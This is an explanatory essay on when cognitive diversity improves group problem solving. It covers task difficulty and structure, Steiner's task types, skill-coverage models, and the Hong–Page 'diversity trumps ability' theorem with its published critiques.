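# When cognitive diversity helps groups solve problems: the role of task difficulty and task structure

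## What the claim says and what it compares

Cognitive diversity is the extent to which the members of a group differ in how they represent a problem, what they know and how they search for answers. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) traces the belief that such differences help a group back to Aristotle and John Stuart Mill. Together, people who know different things and try different approaches cover more of the possible answers, and they are less likely to share a blind spot. But social identity theory holds that people favour those they see as belonging with them, which implies that mixed teams will have more conflict, cooperate less and so perform worse.

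The evidence has not settled whether diversity improves team performance. Wallrich and colleagues combined 2,638 effect sizes from 615 reports on teams and found that every kind of diversity correlated positively with performance on average, but the correlation was below 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that diversity accounts for about 1% of the variation in performance between teams. Even when the average is that small, some teams can gain a good deal while others lose. Responding to similarly mixed results, Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy (2021) argued in *The Diversity Gap* that researchers first need to rethink when they should expect a benefit. The most common answer is that the benefit depends on the task.

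### The claim and what it rests on

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, give that answer in a compact form, as part of a review written for people who build and study machine-learning systems. They begin with demanding tasks, on which there is often no single person whose abilities guarantee the best performance across every variation of the task. People who think alike tend to have the same strengths and the same gaps, so one more of them adds little. People who think differently can cover each other's gaps. Two features of a task can block this benefit, and the argument then runs as follows:

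- Premise 1: when a task is trivial for a person, because it is simple or because the person already has the expertise, that person often has no need to rely on others.
- Premise 2: when a task is regimented, meaning that people carry it out by following prescribed steps, they get no opening to use whatever distinct abilities they have.
- Conclusion: other things equal, diversity is more likely to improve performance on complex tasks and on tasks that demand innovation and creativity.

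For the first premise, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a textbook by William Hoppitt and Kevin Laland and a review by Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018), *Social Learning Strategies*. Both are about social learning, the study of how animals and people learn from one another. The review describes experiments in which humans, bees, fish and monkeys all relied more on information from others as a task became harder. In one, people judged whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles, and they chose to look at social information more often on the harder trials. These results support the premise as worded, but they concern when an individual copies, and the person copied may think exactly as the copier does. The experiments don't show whether groups outperform individuals, or whether diverse groups outperform uniform ones.

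The second premise rests on a single meta-analysis of work teams, *Defying conventional wisdom* (van Dijk, van Engen and van Knippenberg, 2012). It found that task complexity changes the influence of job-related diversity, such as differences in function or tenure.

Even if both premises hold, they only identify conditions under which diversity has little to offer. The claim that it helps elsewhere has to rest on the background argument about complementary strengths. The comparison also changes, since Premise 1 compares a person working alone with a person working with others, while the conclusion compares diverse groups with homogeneous ones. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga partly acknowledge this in a footnote, where they allow that the benefit of working together, in either kind of group, may depend on the abilities the task requires and on how well people communicate. The categories "trivial",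 "regimented" and "complex" also don't divide tasks neatly, since a long tax return is hard for a novice but trivial for an accountant, and regimented for both.

### Cognitive and demographic diversity

Demographic diversity consists of differences in attributes such as gender, ethnicity or age. These differences concern how people socially identify themselves and others. Peters (2021), in *Hidden figures*, counts differences in information, perspective, education or thinking style as cognitive diversity only when they are relevant to the task. A liberal and a conservative who draft a tax policy together probably bring different information to it. If the same two people repair a boiler, their political difference is only demographic.

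Identity diversity and cognitive diversity often go together, because belonging to a social group brings particular experiences. Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021), in *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?*, interviewed 33 fishers, tourism representatives, campaigners, managers and scientists with a stake in the cod fishery of the western Baltic. Each drew a map of what causes what in the fishery. In all five groups, members' maps differed more on average from those of other groups than from each other's, but the gap was statistically significant in only three. The groups were based on working roles, which determine what people see of a fishery every day, so the result may not carry over to gender or age. Aminpour and colleagues also cite a contrary study by Stier and colleagues, in which experts' views of a marine food web varied independently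 of their type of expertise. For numerical estimates, de Oliveira and Nisbett (2018), in *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, showed that a small socially mixed crowd can beat a uniform one only if, among other conditions, social identity predicts people's judgments at least moderately.

Demographic diversity can also change how a group works even when its members think alike. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe evidence that people in visibly mixed groups expect others to hold different information, so they share more of what they know, and that they feel less pressure to conform. The success of a demographically mixed group is therefore weak evidence about cognitive diversity unless someone has measured how its members think.

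### Problems as landscapes

Researchers who model problem solving often picture a problem as a landscape, where each place is a possible solution and its height is that solution's value. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) describes the solvers as climbers looking for the highest peak who can see only the ground close to them.

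Suppose a home baker can vary the amount of yeast and the rising time. The usual yeast with a short rise makes a loaf that scores 6 out of 10. Using less yeast alone makes a dense loaf that scores 3, and a longer rise alone makes a collapsed one that scores 4. Making both changes together gives a 9. A baker who starts with the usual loaf, changes one thing at a time, and keeps a change only if the bread improves will never get past the 6. That loaf is a local peak, which is a solution that a searcher cannot improve with the moves they have, though better solutions exist.

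The baker's habit of changing one thing at a time is a heuristic, a rule for choosing which alternatives to try next. A second baker, who changes yeast and time together, gets from 6 to 9 in a single bake. Whether a loaf is a local peak depends on the baker's heuristic as well as on the bread, so a different heuristic can help. Now suppose instead that less yeast alone had given a 7, and a longer rise alone also a 7. Then each change improves the loaf, both bakers end at 9, and the second baker's heuristic perhaps saves a weekend but doesn't lead to a better loaf. A landscape with gradual slopes and few peaks, like this one, is called smooth, and one with many local peaks is called rugged.

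Each weekend the baker also has to decide whether to make the best loaf so far or an untested one. Using the best option known so far is exploitation. Trying options of unknown value is exploration, which produces some bad bread. Groups face the same choice more acutely, because if all the members adopt the best recipe at once, they get good bread but stop discovering new recipes. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga think that diversity can help groups balance exploitation and exploration, even where the diverse members are less capable on average. They base this on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page.

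### Three things that studies call diversity

In some studies the members of a group have different skills or heuristics, like the two bakers. Gomez and Lazer represent a solution as a string of digits such as 01000. One type of simulated agent might turn a single 0 into a 1, and so could test 11000 or 01100. Another might only turn a 1 into a 0, and could test 00000. Gomez and Lazer call this diversity of ability, though "ability" usually means how well an agent does alone, and they use it to mean the moves an agent can make. These differences last because each agent keeps its own moves, however long the agents work together.

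Questionnaires for work teams mix differences in thinking with differences in beliefs and preferences. *Cognitive Diversity as the Quality of Leadership in Crisis*, on health-service teams during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes a repeatedly used measure that covers ways of thinking, knowledge and abilities, but also how members see the world and what they believe to be right. *The Development and Validation of a Cognitive Diversity Scale*, on Chinese academic research teams, includes values and preferences in its scale. Two bakers who disagree about which recipe will work can bake both and find out, but if they disagree about whether sour bread tastes good, they are not climbing the same hill in the landscape picture. A high score on such a questionnaire is therefore not enough to tell whether a team has a rich stock of methods or members who want different things.

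A group can also be diverse only because its members are currently trying different solutions. This transient diversity disappears as members copy one another. Gomez and Lazer call it diversity of knowledge, and their simulation shows why it should be distinguished from differences in moves. They linked each of 100 agents to four neighbours. An agent copied a neighbour's solution if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change. When the agents had different moves, the population did best with the types intermixed, in both the short and long run. When the agents differed in the solutions they held, placing similar solutions next to one another gave the best long-run results, because the population then took longer to settle on a single solution.

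Some measures of diversity are looser still. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, analysed 500 online conversations in which small groups worked on the Wason card selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Their measures of cognitive diversity included the number of ideas the group started with and the size of the group. Both were associated with more successful discussion. But a larger group is more likely to include someone who sees the answer, even if all its members think the same way, so the result for group size is hard to attribute to diversity.

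### Compared with whom

Testing the standard claim requires comparing a diverse group with a homogeneous one, whose members share a way of thinking. A diverse group can also be compared with a group of the people who do best on the task when working alone, whatever mix of thinking that produces. This comparison matters to anyone choosing between hiring for difference and hiring for test scores. Comparing the group with the best individual shows whether a group was needed at all.

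A nominal group is the same number of people working separately, with their results pooled afterwards. If the problem has a recognisable right answer, pooling means taking the best answer anyone produced. If the task is to estimate a number, it usually means averaging. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, makes the same distinction between collective problem solving, in which people adopt better solutions from one another, and the wisdom of the crowd, in which an outside method combines independent estimates. A nominal group made up of the diverse group's own members is just as diverse but has no discussion, so the difference between the two groups' results shows how much talking helped or hurt.

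The popular statistic that diverse teams make better decisions 87 percent of the time comes from a study by the start-up Cloverpop that compared diverse teams with individuals, according to Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive*. The figure is easy to mistake for a comparison with teams of similar people, but it doesn't show whether such teams would have beaten those individuals just as often.

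Researchers tend to treat the homogeneous group as a neutral baseline and attribute any difference in performance to diversity. *Rethinking the Baseline in Diversity Research* argues that homogeneity has effects of its own. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give an example: people in homogeneous groups overestimate how much the others already know, and fail to mention things. So if a diverse group beats a homogeneous one, the diverse group may have gained from its differences, or the homogeneous group may have done worse than its members could have done separately. Comparing each group with its own nominal group would show which happened.

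Diverse groups can also outperform groups of the most able, at least for estimates. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* describes an experiment in which crowds that mixed intuitive and analytical judgments were more accurate than purely analytical crowds, even though analytical judgments were individually more accurate. This is probably because the two kinds of judgment erred in less similar ways, so more of the errors cancelled out.

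### Measured by what

Studies also differ in what they measure, which may be quality (the value of the final answer, or the share of problems solved), time (how long the group takes to reach an answer), or effort per result (usually in person-hours or trials). According to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, diversity encourages critical discussion, which tends to make groups more reliable by delaying agreement, so their answers may be better but take longer. They also describe an experiment by Katherine Phillips and colleagues in which socially mixed groups were more often correct, but their members felt more discomfort and uncertainty. A survey asking members how well they had worked could have ranked the groups in the opposite order.

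An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Three people with different methods work on the same 100 puzzles. Alone they solve 60, 50 and 40, and because they tend to miss different ones, at least one of them solves 85 of the puzzles. When they work together they solve 75, because they lose some right answers in the discussion.

| Who works on the puzzles | Solved | Hours | Person-hours | Solved per person-hour |
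|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diverse group, together | 75 | 5 | 15 | 5.0 |
| A homogeneous group of three | 55 | 3 | 9 | 6.1 |
| The three ablest people, together | 78 | 4 | 12 | 6.5 |
| The best member of the diverse group, alone | 60 | 6 | 6 | 10.0 |
| The diverse three as a nominal group | 85 | 6 | 18 | 4.7 |

The diverse group solves more puzzles than its own best member or the homogeneous group, but fewer than the ablest three or the nominal group. It takes longer than both other groups that work together, but less time than its members take alone. It solves fewer puzzles per person-hour than the homogeneous group (5.0 against 6.1), and on this measure it beats only the nominal group, which solved the most puzzles in total.

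## Easy tasks and how members' contributions combine

In the puzzle example, the best of the three people solved 60 of the 100 puzzles alone, which left 40 for the others to add. If that person had solved 98, the other two could have added at most two more, even with entirely different methods.

### Why an easy task leaves little to gain

Two mathematicians, Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, made this precise in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society in January 2023. In their model there are n skills in all. A problem is a set of p of those skills, and any one of them is enough to make progress on it. A large p therefore means an easy problem, and p = 1 means the hardest kind. An agent with s skills makes progress if at least one of them is among the p. Averaged over all problems with the same p, the probability of progress is

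1 − C(n−s, p) / C(n, p)

where C(n, p) is the number of ways to choose p things out of n. The fraction is the share of problems on which the agent lacks every useful skill.

With n = 10 skills and s = 3 skills per agent, there are ten possible problems when p = 1. An agent can make no progress on seven of them, so its probability of progress is 0.30. When p = 5, there are 252 possible problems and the agent can make no progress on only 21, so the probability rises to 0.92. A group's skills are all the skills its members have between them, so three agents with the same three skills have only three as a group, while three agents with no skills in common have nine.

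| Useful skills (p) | Three clones | Three agents with no shared skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hardest) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The ceiling limits the gains from ability as well as from diversity. Teaching each clone the same fourth skill would add 0.10 at p = 1, about 0.06 at p = 5 and nothing at p = 8. Easy tasks therefore make it hard to detect the effect of any feature of a group's composition.

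Differences also stop mattering on easy problems for a second reason, which applies when agents can have a skill in part. Geller and Misiurewicz give each skill a strength between 0 and 1, the chance that it works when it is relevant. They consider pairs of agents, each with two skills of strength 0.5 out of 20 possible skills. On the hardest problems, a pair with the same two skills succeeds 7.5% of the time and a pair with four different skills 10% of the time. On the easiest, where all 20 skills are useful, both pairs succeed 94% of the time. Diversity doesn't reduce the remaining 6% of failures because each pair makes four attempts with a 50% chance of success, whichever skills it uses.

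A weaker pair with four different skills of strength 0.4 beats the pair of 0.5-strength clones on the hardest problems (8% against 7.5%) but loses to it on the easiest (87% against 94%). Geller and Misiurewicz say they do not know how far this example applies to real life. They also prove that, for a typical agent and any chosen set of difficulties, there can be another agent who does better at those difficulties and worse at all the others. So ranking people by their scores on easy problems may be a bad guide to whom to hire for hard ones.

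Human evidence on this point includes an experiment in which 57 students worked on a sliding-tile puzzle. Groups could outperform individuals on difficult problems but not on easy ones (Steinbock, Kaplan and colleagues, 2002, *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving*).

### Additive, disjunctive and conjunctive tasks

An easy task can still be large. In an interview with Farrell in *Diversity isn't just about justice*, Scott Page gave the example of chopping wood. If one person fells ten trees an hour and another fells eight, together they fell 18. They finish sooner by working together, even though neither needs the other's way of thinking.

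The psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks by how members' results combine. He set out the approach in Steiner (1966), *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, and a book of 1972 gave it the form that researchers still use. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe the main kinds:

- On an additive task the group's result is the sum of what its members do, as with felling trees or pulling a weight.
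- On a disjunctive task the group settles on one member's proposal, as when it solves a problem, so one success is enough.
- On a conjunctive task every member has to succeed. A roped party reaches the summit only if all its climbers get past the overhang.

For each kind of task, Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck define a group's potential as what its members would have achieved as a nominal group, working separately and then pooling their results. The potential is the members' total on an additive task, the best member's result on a disjunctive task, and the weakest member's result on a conjunctive task. In their invented example, one person pulls 100 kg and a group of four pulls 105 kg. The group beats the individual but falls far short of its potential of 400 kg. This shortfall is process loss, the performance that a group loses to coordination, communication and lowered effort.

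Cognitive diversity is irrelevant to some additive tasks, such as felling trees, but it matters in brainstorming, where researchers count an idea once however many members have it. Suppose two people produce ten ideas each. If they think alike and have seven in common, the pair has 13 different ideas, compared with 19 if they have only one in common.

On a disjunctive task, the chance that a group of k people contains at least one who succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)^k, where P is each person's chance and one person's success doesn't affect the odds of another's. With P at 50%, a second member raises the group's chance to 75% and a third to 87.5%, while a 21st adds less than one in a million. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used this formula to re-examine an experiment by Shaw that researchers often cited as proof that discussion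 makes groups better at solving problems. Shaw had given river-crossing puzzles and a disc-moving puzzle to 21 individuals and five groups of four. Three of the individuals solved the first puzzle, so the formula predicts that 46% of groups would, and three of the five did. On the third puzzle it predicts 33%, and two of the five groups succeeded. With so few groups, the differences between the predictions and the results could easily be chance, so the groups may have done better than individuals on these puzzles only because each had four chances to include a solver. The formula doesn't explain the second puzzle, which three groups solved although no individual did.

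Lorge and Solomon then supposed that a puzzle has two stages and that a group pools its members' abilities at each. Someone who can do only the first stage and someone who can do only the second would solve it together, though neither could alone. If 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and the rest neither, 61% of four-person groups would solve the first puzzle, close to the 60% that Shaw saw. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to fit Shaw's result, so the match illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. In this version, a group can succeed by combining members who can do different stages, whereas in the simple formula it needs one member who can solve the whole puzzle.

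*Optimal team composition for tool-based problem solving* (Bendor and Page, 2019) assumes a disjunctive task, in which people apply tools to a problem and the team succeeds if any member finds a solution. The best newcomer is the one most likely to apply a tool that is both new to the team and effective. Bendor and Page also find that variety of tools becomes more valuable as members' average skill rises. For example, suppose that tool A can solve half of all problems and tool B can solve 30%, independently of each other, and that a team already has one person using A. If people apply their tools correctly half the time, adding a second A user is slightly better than adding a B user (the team solves 37.5% of problems against 36.3%), because the first may well have misapplied A. If they apply them correctly 90% of the time, adding the B user is clearly better (59.9% against 49.5%), because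 the first person has probably applied A correctly already.

### The same groups on opposite tasks

Changing only the rule for combining members' contributions can reverse which of two groups does better. Three clones who always succeed or fail together, and who succeed 70% of the time, score 0.70 whether the task needs one success or three. Suppose three other people each succeed only 60% of the time, but independently. On a disjunctive task, which needs one success, they fail only if all three fail, so they score 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94. On a conjunctive task, all three must succeed, so they score 0.6³ = 0.22.

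| Group of three | Disjunctive task | Conjunctive task |
|---|---|---|
| Clones, 70% each | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Independent members, 70% each | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Independent members, 60% each | 0.94 | 0.22 |

The middle row shows that most of the difference comes from independence and only a little from the ten-point gap in ability. To match the clones, each independent member needs to succeed only 33% of the time on the disjunctive task, but 89% of the time on the conjunctive one.

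For example, three climbers who are all strong on rock and weak on ice will all get up any rock route, but none will get up an ice route. If one is weak on rock, another on ice and the third in thin air, they can all reach the summit only by a route that avoids rock, ice and thin air. But if only one of them has to reach the summit, the mixed group will nearly always include someone suited to the route.

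Economists have reached a similar conclusion using a different approach. Prat (1998), in *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?*, asked whether an organisation should hire people with similar or different backgrounds. According to Taylor and Wait (2023), the answer he published in 2002 was that similar skills suit jobs that are strategic complements, and different backgrounds suit jobs that are strategic substitutes. Roughly, jobs are complements when each person benefits from matching what the others do, and substitutes when one person's contribution makes another's similar contribution less useful. Taylor and Wait give synchronised swimming as an example of the first and a mathematics olympiad as an example of the second. Synchronised swimming requires more than each member succeeding, because the swimmers' similarity is part of the performance.

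Differences between members can also matter when a task is easy for each of them. In a conjunctive task, where one mistake ruins the result, they can do harm. Suppose ten people each have a simple step to do and each gets it right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the group succeeds only about 60% of the time, compared with 95% if they all make mistakes on the same occasions.

It isn't always obvious which kind a task is. *Let's Get Out of Here!*, a study of escape-room teams, treats the escape room as mainly additive because one or a few members could hardly finish it alone. But it also looks disjunctive, since a lock opens as soon as one player finds the code. The classification determines which score researchers use for the team. On additive tasks they average the members' scores, while on conjunctive tasks they take the lowest and on disjunctive tasks the highest, as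 *The Insensitive Ruins It All* explains. A study that uses the wrong score can miss a real effect of group composition.

### When no member covers the task

Steiner also separated unitary tasks, in which everybody does the same thing, from divisible ones, in which members can take different parts. If the roped party lets its ice climber lead on the ice, fix ropes and help the others up, it does better than its weakest member would alone. *Team formation with complementary skills* reports an experiment on a task where the weakest part sets the result, in which letting people choose their teammates raised output most when members could specialise.

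If a divisible task needs nine kinds of expertise and nobody has all nine, a group of people with identical skills can't finish it. Kiss (2026) simulated this situation in *Role of Diversity in Team Performance*, using ten agents, representing managers, and seven tasks. Each task had nine components, such as marketing or manufacturing, and each component needed some amount of work. All agents had the same total skill, but specialists had all of it in one function, while generalists had it spread evenly over all nine. An agent worked on a task until it got stuck, and could then pass the task on, but only to an agent with similar enough skills.

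Teams of specialists did badly when the similarity rule stopped them from passing tasks to specialists in other functions. Adding more kinds of specialist didn't help, because each could finish only one component. Once Kiss let everyone pass tasks to everyone, specialist teams did better the more functions they covered. Generalists completed every task without help. The model gives them an advantage, though, because its agents work on all the unfinished components at once, so generalists lose no time switching. Specialists are needed when no such generalist is available, but only if they can pass work to one another.

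Kiss wanted to explain why two studies of management teams disagreed. Bunderson and Sutcliffe (2002) studied 44 teams in a large American company and found that performance was lower when managers' main areas of expertise differed more. Zhou and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in 762 young Chinese firms. Kiss simulated the change from a team whose members all had the same main area of expertise to one whose main areas were evenly spread. This lowered performance by about 13 percentage points when skills were scattered over all nine areas. In teams built so that some areas were barely covered, it raised performance by about 3 points, though this gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The simulation therefore reproduces the harm convincingly but the benefit only weakly. It also shows that two teams can have identical scores on the usual diversity measures while one of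 them lacks expertise the task requires.

Kiss proposes another measure, the Skill Diversity Index, which totals the team's skill in each function and equals 1 when those totals are equal. A team that lacks a function can still score higher than one that covers them all. On a task that needs three functions, a team with half its skill in each of two functions and none in the third scores 0.75 but can never finish. A team with 80% of its skill in one function and 10% in each of the others scores 0.51 and can finish, though slowly. For a task that needs every function, the first thing to check is whether the team has some skill in each one.

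### Gains at every level of difficulty

Carletti, Guarino and colleagues (2020), in *Problem Solving*, put these pieces into one formula. A task involves D topics and has a difficulty τ between 0 and 1. An agent has some level of knowledge on each topic, also between 0 and 1, and solves the task only if every level reaches τ. When N agents work together, the group's knowledge of each topic is that of its best member on that topic. The task is thus conjunctive across topics but disjunctive across people within each topic. If knowledge levels are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, an individual succeeds with probability (1 − τ)^D and the group with probability (1 − τ^N)^D. Carletti and colleagues call the difference collective intelligence. For five agents and five topics it comes out as follows:

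| Difficulty (τ) | Individual | Group of five | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Five clones would know only what any one of them knows, so the individual column also gives the score of a homogeneous group, and the difference between that score and the diverse group's is what diversity adds. This difference is small when the task is easy or so hard that even the pooled knowledge falls short. It also depends on the number of topics. At τ = 0.1, an individual has a 90% chance of success with one topic and a 35% chance with ten, while the group of five remains almost certain to succeed. A task can therefore be hard for one person, and worth giving to a group, simply because it covers many topics.

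Carletti and colleagues also varied how much the agents knew on average. As the agents became more knowledgeable, the group's advantage shrank on easy tasks, grew and then shrank on moderately difficult ones, and kept growing on harder ones. They suggest that this may be why one set of experiments found that members' average IQ hardly predicted a group's performance, while another found that IQ explained it almost completely. The suggestion is plausible, but they fitted it to existing results, and they recommend new experiments that control difficulty. They also assume perfect communication, so the group columns show a group's potential before any process loss, such as following the wrong member when another knows more.

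The skills model seemed to give a different result, with the largest gain from diversity on the hardest problems, but that was because nine skills out of ten cover nearly every problem. With 100 possible skills instead of ten, three agents with three different skills each beat three clones by 0.06 at p = 1, by 0.36 at p = 10 and by 0.12 at p = 50. In both models, diversity helps most when one member will probably fail but the members' combined skills are probably enough, so making a task harder can move it into or out of that range.

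## The argument that diverse groups can beat able ones

In the puzzle example, the three ablest people together solved 78 puzzles, three more than the diverse group. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, set out conditions under which the diverse group should do better. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem. The scores run from 60% to 90%, so all the applicants are capable. They ask whether the organisation should hire 20 of the top scorers or 20 people at random. Earlier research didn't answer this question because it had compared diverse groups with homogeneous groups of equal ability, or with the best individual.

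Hong and Page argued for choosing 20 applicants at random over the 20 top scorers. They reasoned that as the pool of applicants grows, the top scorers become more alike, until their lack of variety hurts the group more than their extra ability helps it. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability" and supported it with a computer simulation and a mathematical theorem.

### Jumping around a ring

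In the simulation, 2,000 points on a ring represent possible solutions, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. The ring is an extremely rugged landscape because a point's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values. All agents search the same ring and differ only in their heuristics, each of which consists of three different jump lengths in a fixed order.

Hong and Page illustrate this with the heuristic (1, 4, 11) on a smaller ring of 200 points. The route below is theirs, but the values are invented. The agent starts at point 194, worth 50, and checks the point one step ahead. Point 195 is worth only 31, so the agent stays and checks four steps ahead. Point 198 is worth 64, so the agent moves there. Its next jump is 11, which leads past the end of the ring to point 9 (198 + 11 − 200), worth 83. The agent moves there and goes back to its first jump. If points 10, 13 and 20 all have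 lower values, it stops, because point 9 is a local peak for this agent.

The agents in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. A second agent, with the heuristic (2, 7, 12), starts at point 9. Point 11 is lower, but point 16 has a value of 91, so the agent moves there and finds nothing better 12, 2 or 7 steps further on. The first agent then gets another turn from point 16. If it finds nothing better either, the group stops with a value of 91. A group can therefore get stuck only at a point that is a local peak for every member.

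With jumps of up to 12 points, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. Hong and Page scored each agent by the average value at which it stopped across all 2,000 starting points. They then compared the ten highest-scoring agents with ten chosen at random. They measured a group's diversity as the share of the three positions at which two heuristics have different numbers, averaged over all pairs in the group. The table gives the averages over 50 trials.

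| Set-up | Score, best agents | Score, random agents | Diversity, best | Diversity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, jumps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 agents, jumps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 agents, jumps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The group of random agents outperformed the group of the best agents each time. Its lead was smaller in groups of 20, because the larger group of best agents included more varied heuristics. Allowing jumps of up to 20 raised the number of possible agents to 6,840 and widened the lead.

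In one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the ten best agents averaged 87.1 alone and scored 93.2 together, a gain of 6.1 points. The ten random agents averaged 85.6 alone and scored 94.7 together, a gain of 9.1. The random group finished ahead because it gained 3 points more from working together, which outweighed its 1.5-point disadvantage in ability. That disadvantage was small because only three points separated the best of all the agents (87.3) from the worst (84.3). In the hiring example, by contrast, the scores differ by up to 30 points.

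### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is more general. An agent is any rule that leads from a starting solution x to a stopping point φ(x). Each solution has a value V(x) between 0 and 1, and only the best solution, x*, has the value 1. Hong and Page make four assumptions:

- Agents never make things worse: V(φ(x)) is at least V(x). An agent that starts again from its own stopping point stays there.
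- The problem is difficult: for every agent, there is at least one starting point from which it fails to reach x*.
- The agents are diverse: at every solution other than x*, at least one agent doesn't get stuck.
- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

"Difficult" means much less here than it does in ordinary speech. A problem counts as difficult even if the best agent finds the optimum from 1,999 of 2,000 starting points. In that case, the random group would win by at most 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that diversity helps more as problems get harder. It also can't apply to a choice between two options, because some agent would have to be able to move from the wrong option to the right one. That agent would always succeed, so the problem would not be difficult.

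Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example with four solutions and three agents that meets all the assumptions. The table lists where each agent stops.

| Starting solution | Value | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |
| Average score | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

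Agent 1 is the best agent, but it gets stuck at b. If Agent 2 joins it, the pair always reaches d. From a, Agent 1 moves to b, Agent 2 moves to c, and Agent 1 moves to d.

Hong and Page then form groups by drawing agents at random with replacement. They prove that, with probability 1, some group size N₁ and pool size N exist for which N₁ randomly drawn agents outperform the best N₁ agents in a separate pool of N draws.

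The proof has two parts. The first shows that a large enough random group always finds the optimum. At any wrong solution, at least one agent doesn't get stuck. If each agent has a probability of at least m of being picked in each draw, the chance that all n agents drawn get stuck at that solution is at most (1 − m)ⁿ. The sum of these bounds over all the wrong solutions shrinks towards zero as n grows. In Romaniega's example, where the three agents are equally likely to be drawn, the sum is 3 × (2/3)ⁿ, which is 5% for ten draws and 0.1% for 20.

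The second part shows that the group of best agents does no better than the best agent alone. As the pool grows, it contains more copies of the best agent, until there are enough to fill all N₁ places in the group. Copies get stuck at the same points, so together they do exactly as well as one copy, which by assumption sometimes fails. In the example, a pool of 100 draws contains about 33 copies of Agent 1, so the best 20 are almost certainly all copies of Agent 1 and score 0.75. A group of 20 random draws almost certainly scores 1.00.

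### Ties, and the charge of triviality

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page worded it. Her counterexample has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. At each solution worth 2, some agent will move, as the diversity assumption requires, but only to the other solution worth 2. A group that starts at either one never reaches the solution worth 3.

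According to Romaniega, Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a simple tie-breaking rule solves the problem, since shoppers who are indifferent between an apple and an orange still reach the cashier. Romaniega objects that a tie-breaking rule can choose between the two middle solutions, but nobody in the group knows how to get from either of them to the best one. He is right, but the theorem is easy to repair. It holds if no two solutions have the same value, or if at every wrong solution some agent can find a strictly better one. Page said in a 2015 letter that he had meant the second condition.

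Thompson's larger complaint is that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions already imply that all the agents together never fail, that the best agent sometimes fails, and that copies of the best agent do no better than one. So the whole collection must beat the copies. She illustrates the proof with a die whose six faces each stand for an agent. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every face, and 10,000 throws will almost certainly include the best agent's face at least fifty times. So fifty random picks outperform the "best fifty" of 10,000 picks, which are all copies of the best agent.

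Landemore and Sakai (2024), in *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, reply that every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, has used Hong and Page's result to argue for democracy. She and Sakai compare the result with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters are each slightly more likely than not to be right, and vote independently, a majority of a very large electorate is almost certain to be right. That conclusion also follows from its premises, and it still surprises people. Romaniega considers the comparison unfair because it takes mathematics to see why the jury theorem holds, while Hong and Page's conclusion is obvious once the assumptions are listed.

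Even a trivial theorem can be useful if its premises describe real cases, so the argument is better settled by examining them. In *Comments on “Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes”*, Mayo-Wilson argues that Hong and Page's model refutes the common assumption that the best individuals always make the best group, as they do in a relay team. The model describes at least one way of solving problems in which this assumption fails, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Page defended the theorem in similar terms in 2015, saying that he and Hong had identified sufficient conditions for the result and that nobody could prove that diverse groups always win.

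### The best group as copies of one agent

The proof requires copies of the same problem solver, but people who hire a team choose among different individuals. Romaniega points out that the theorem therefore doesn't answer the question about the 1,000 applicants. It compares the single best applicant with a group that contains everyone needed to outperform that applicant, and the group may include the applicant too. Thompson similarly notes that the theorem would apply to Page's advice on picking 200 employees from a pool of thousands only if the employer could clone the applicants.

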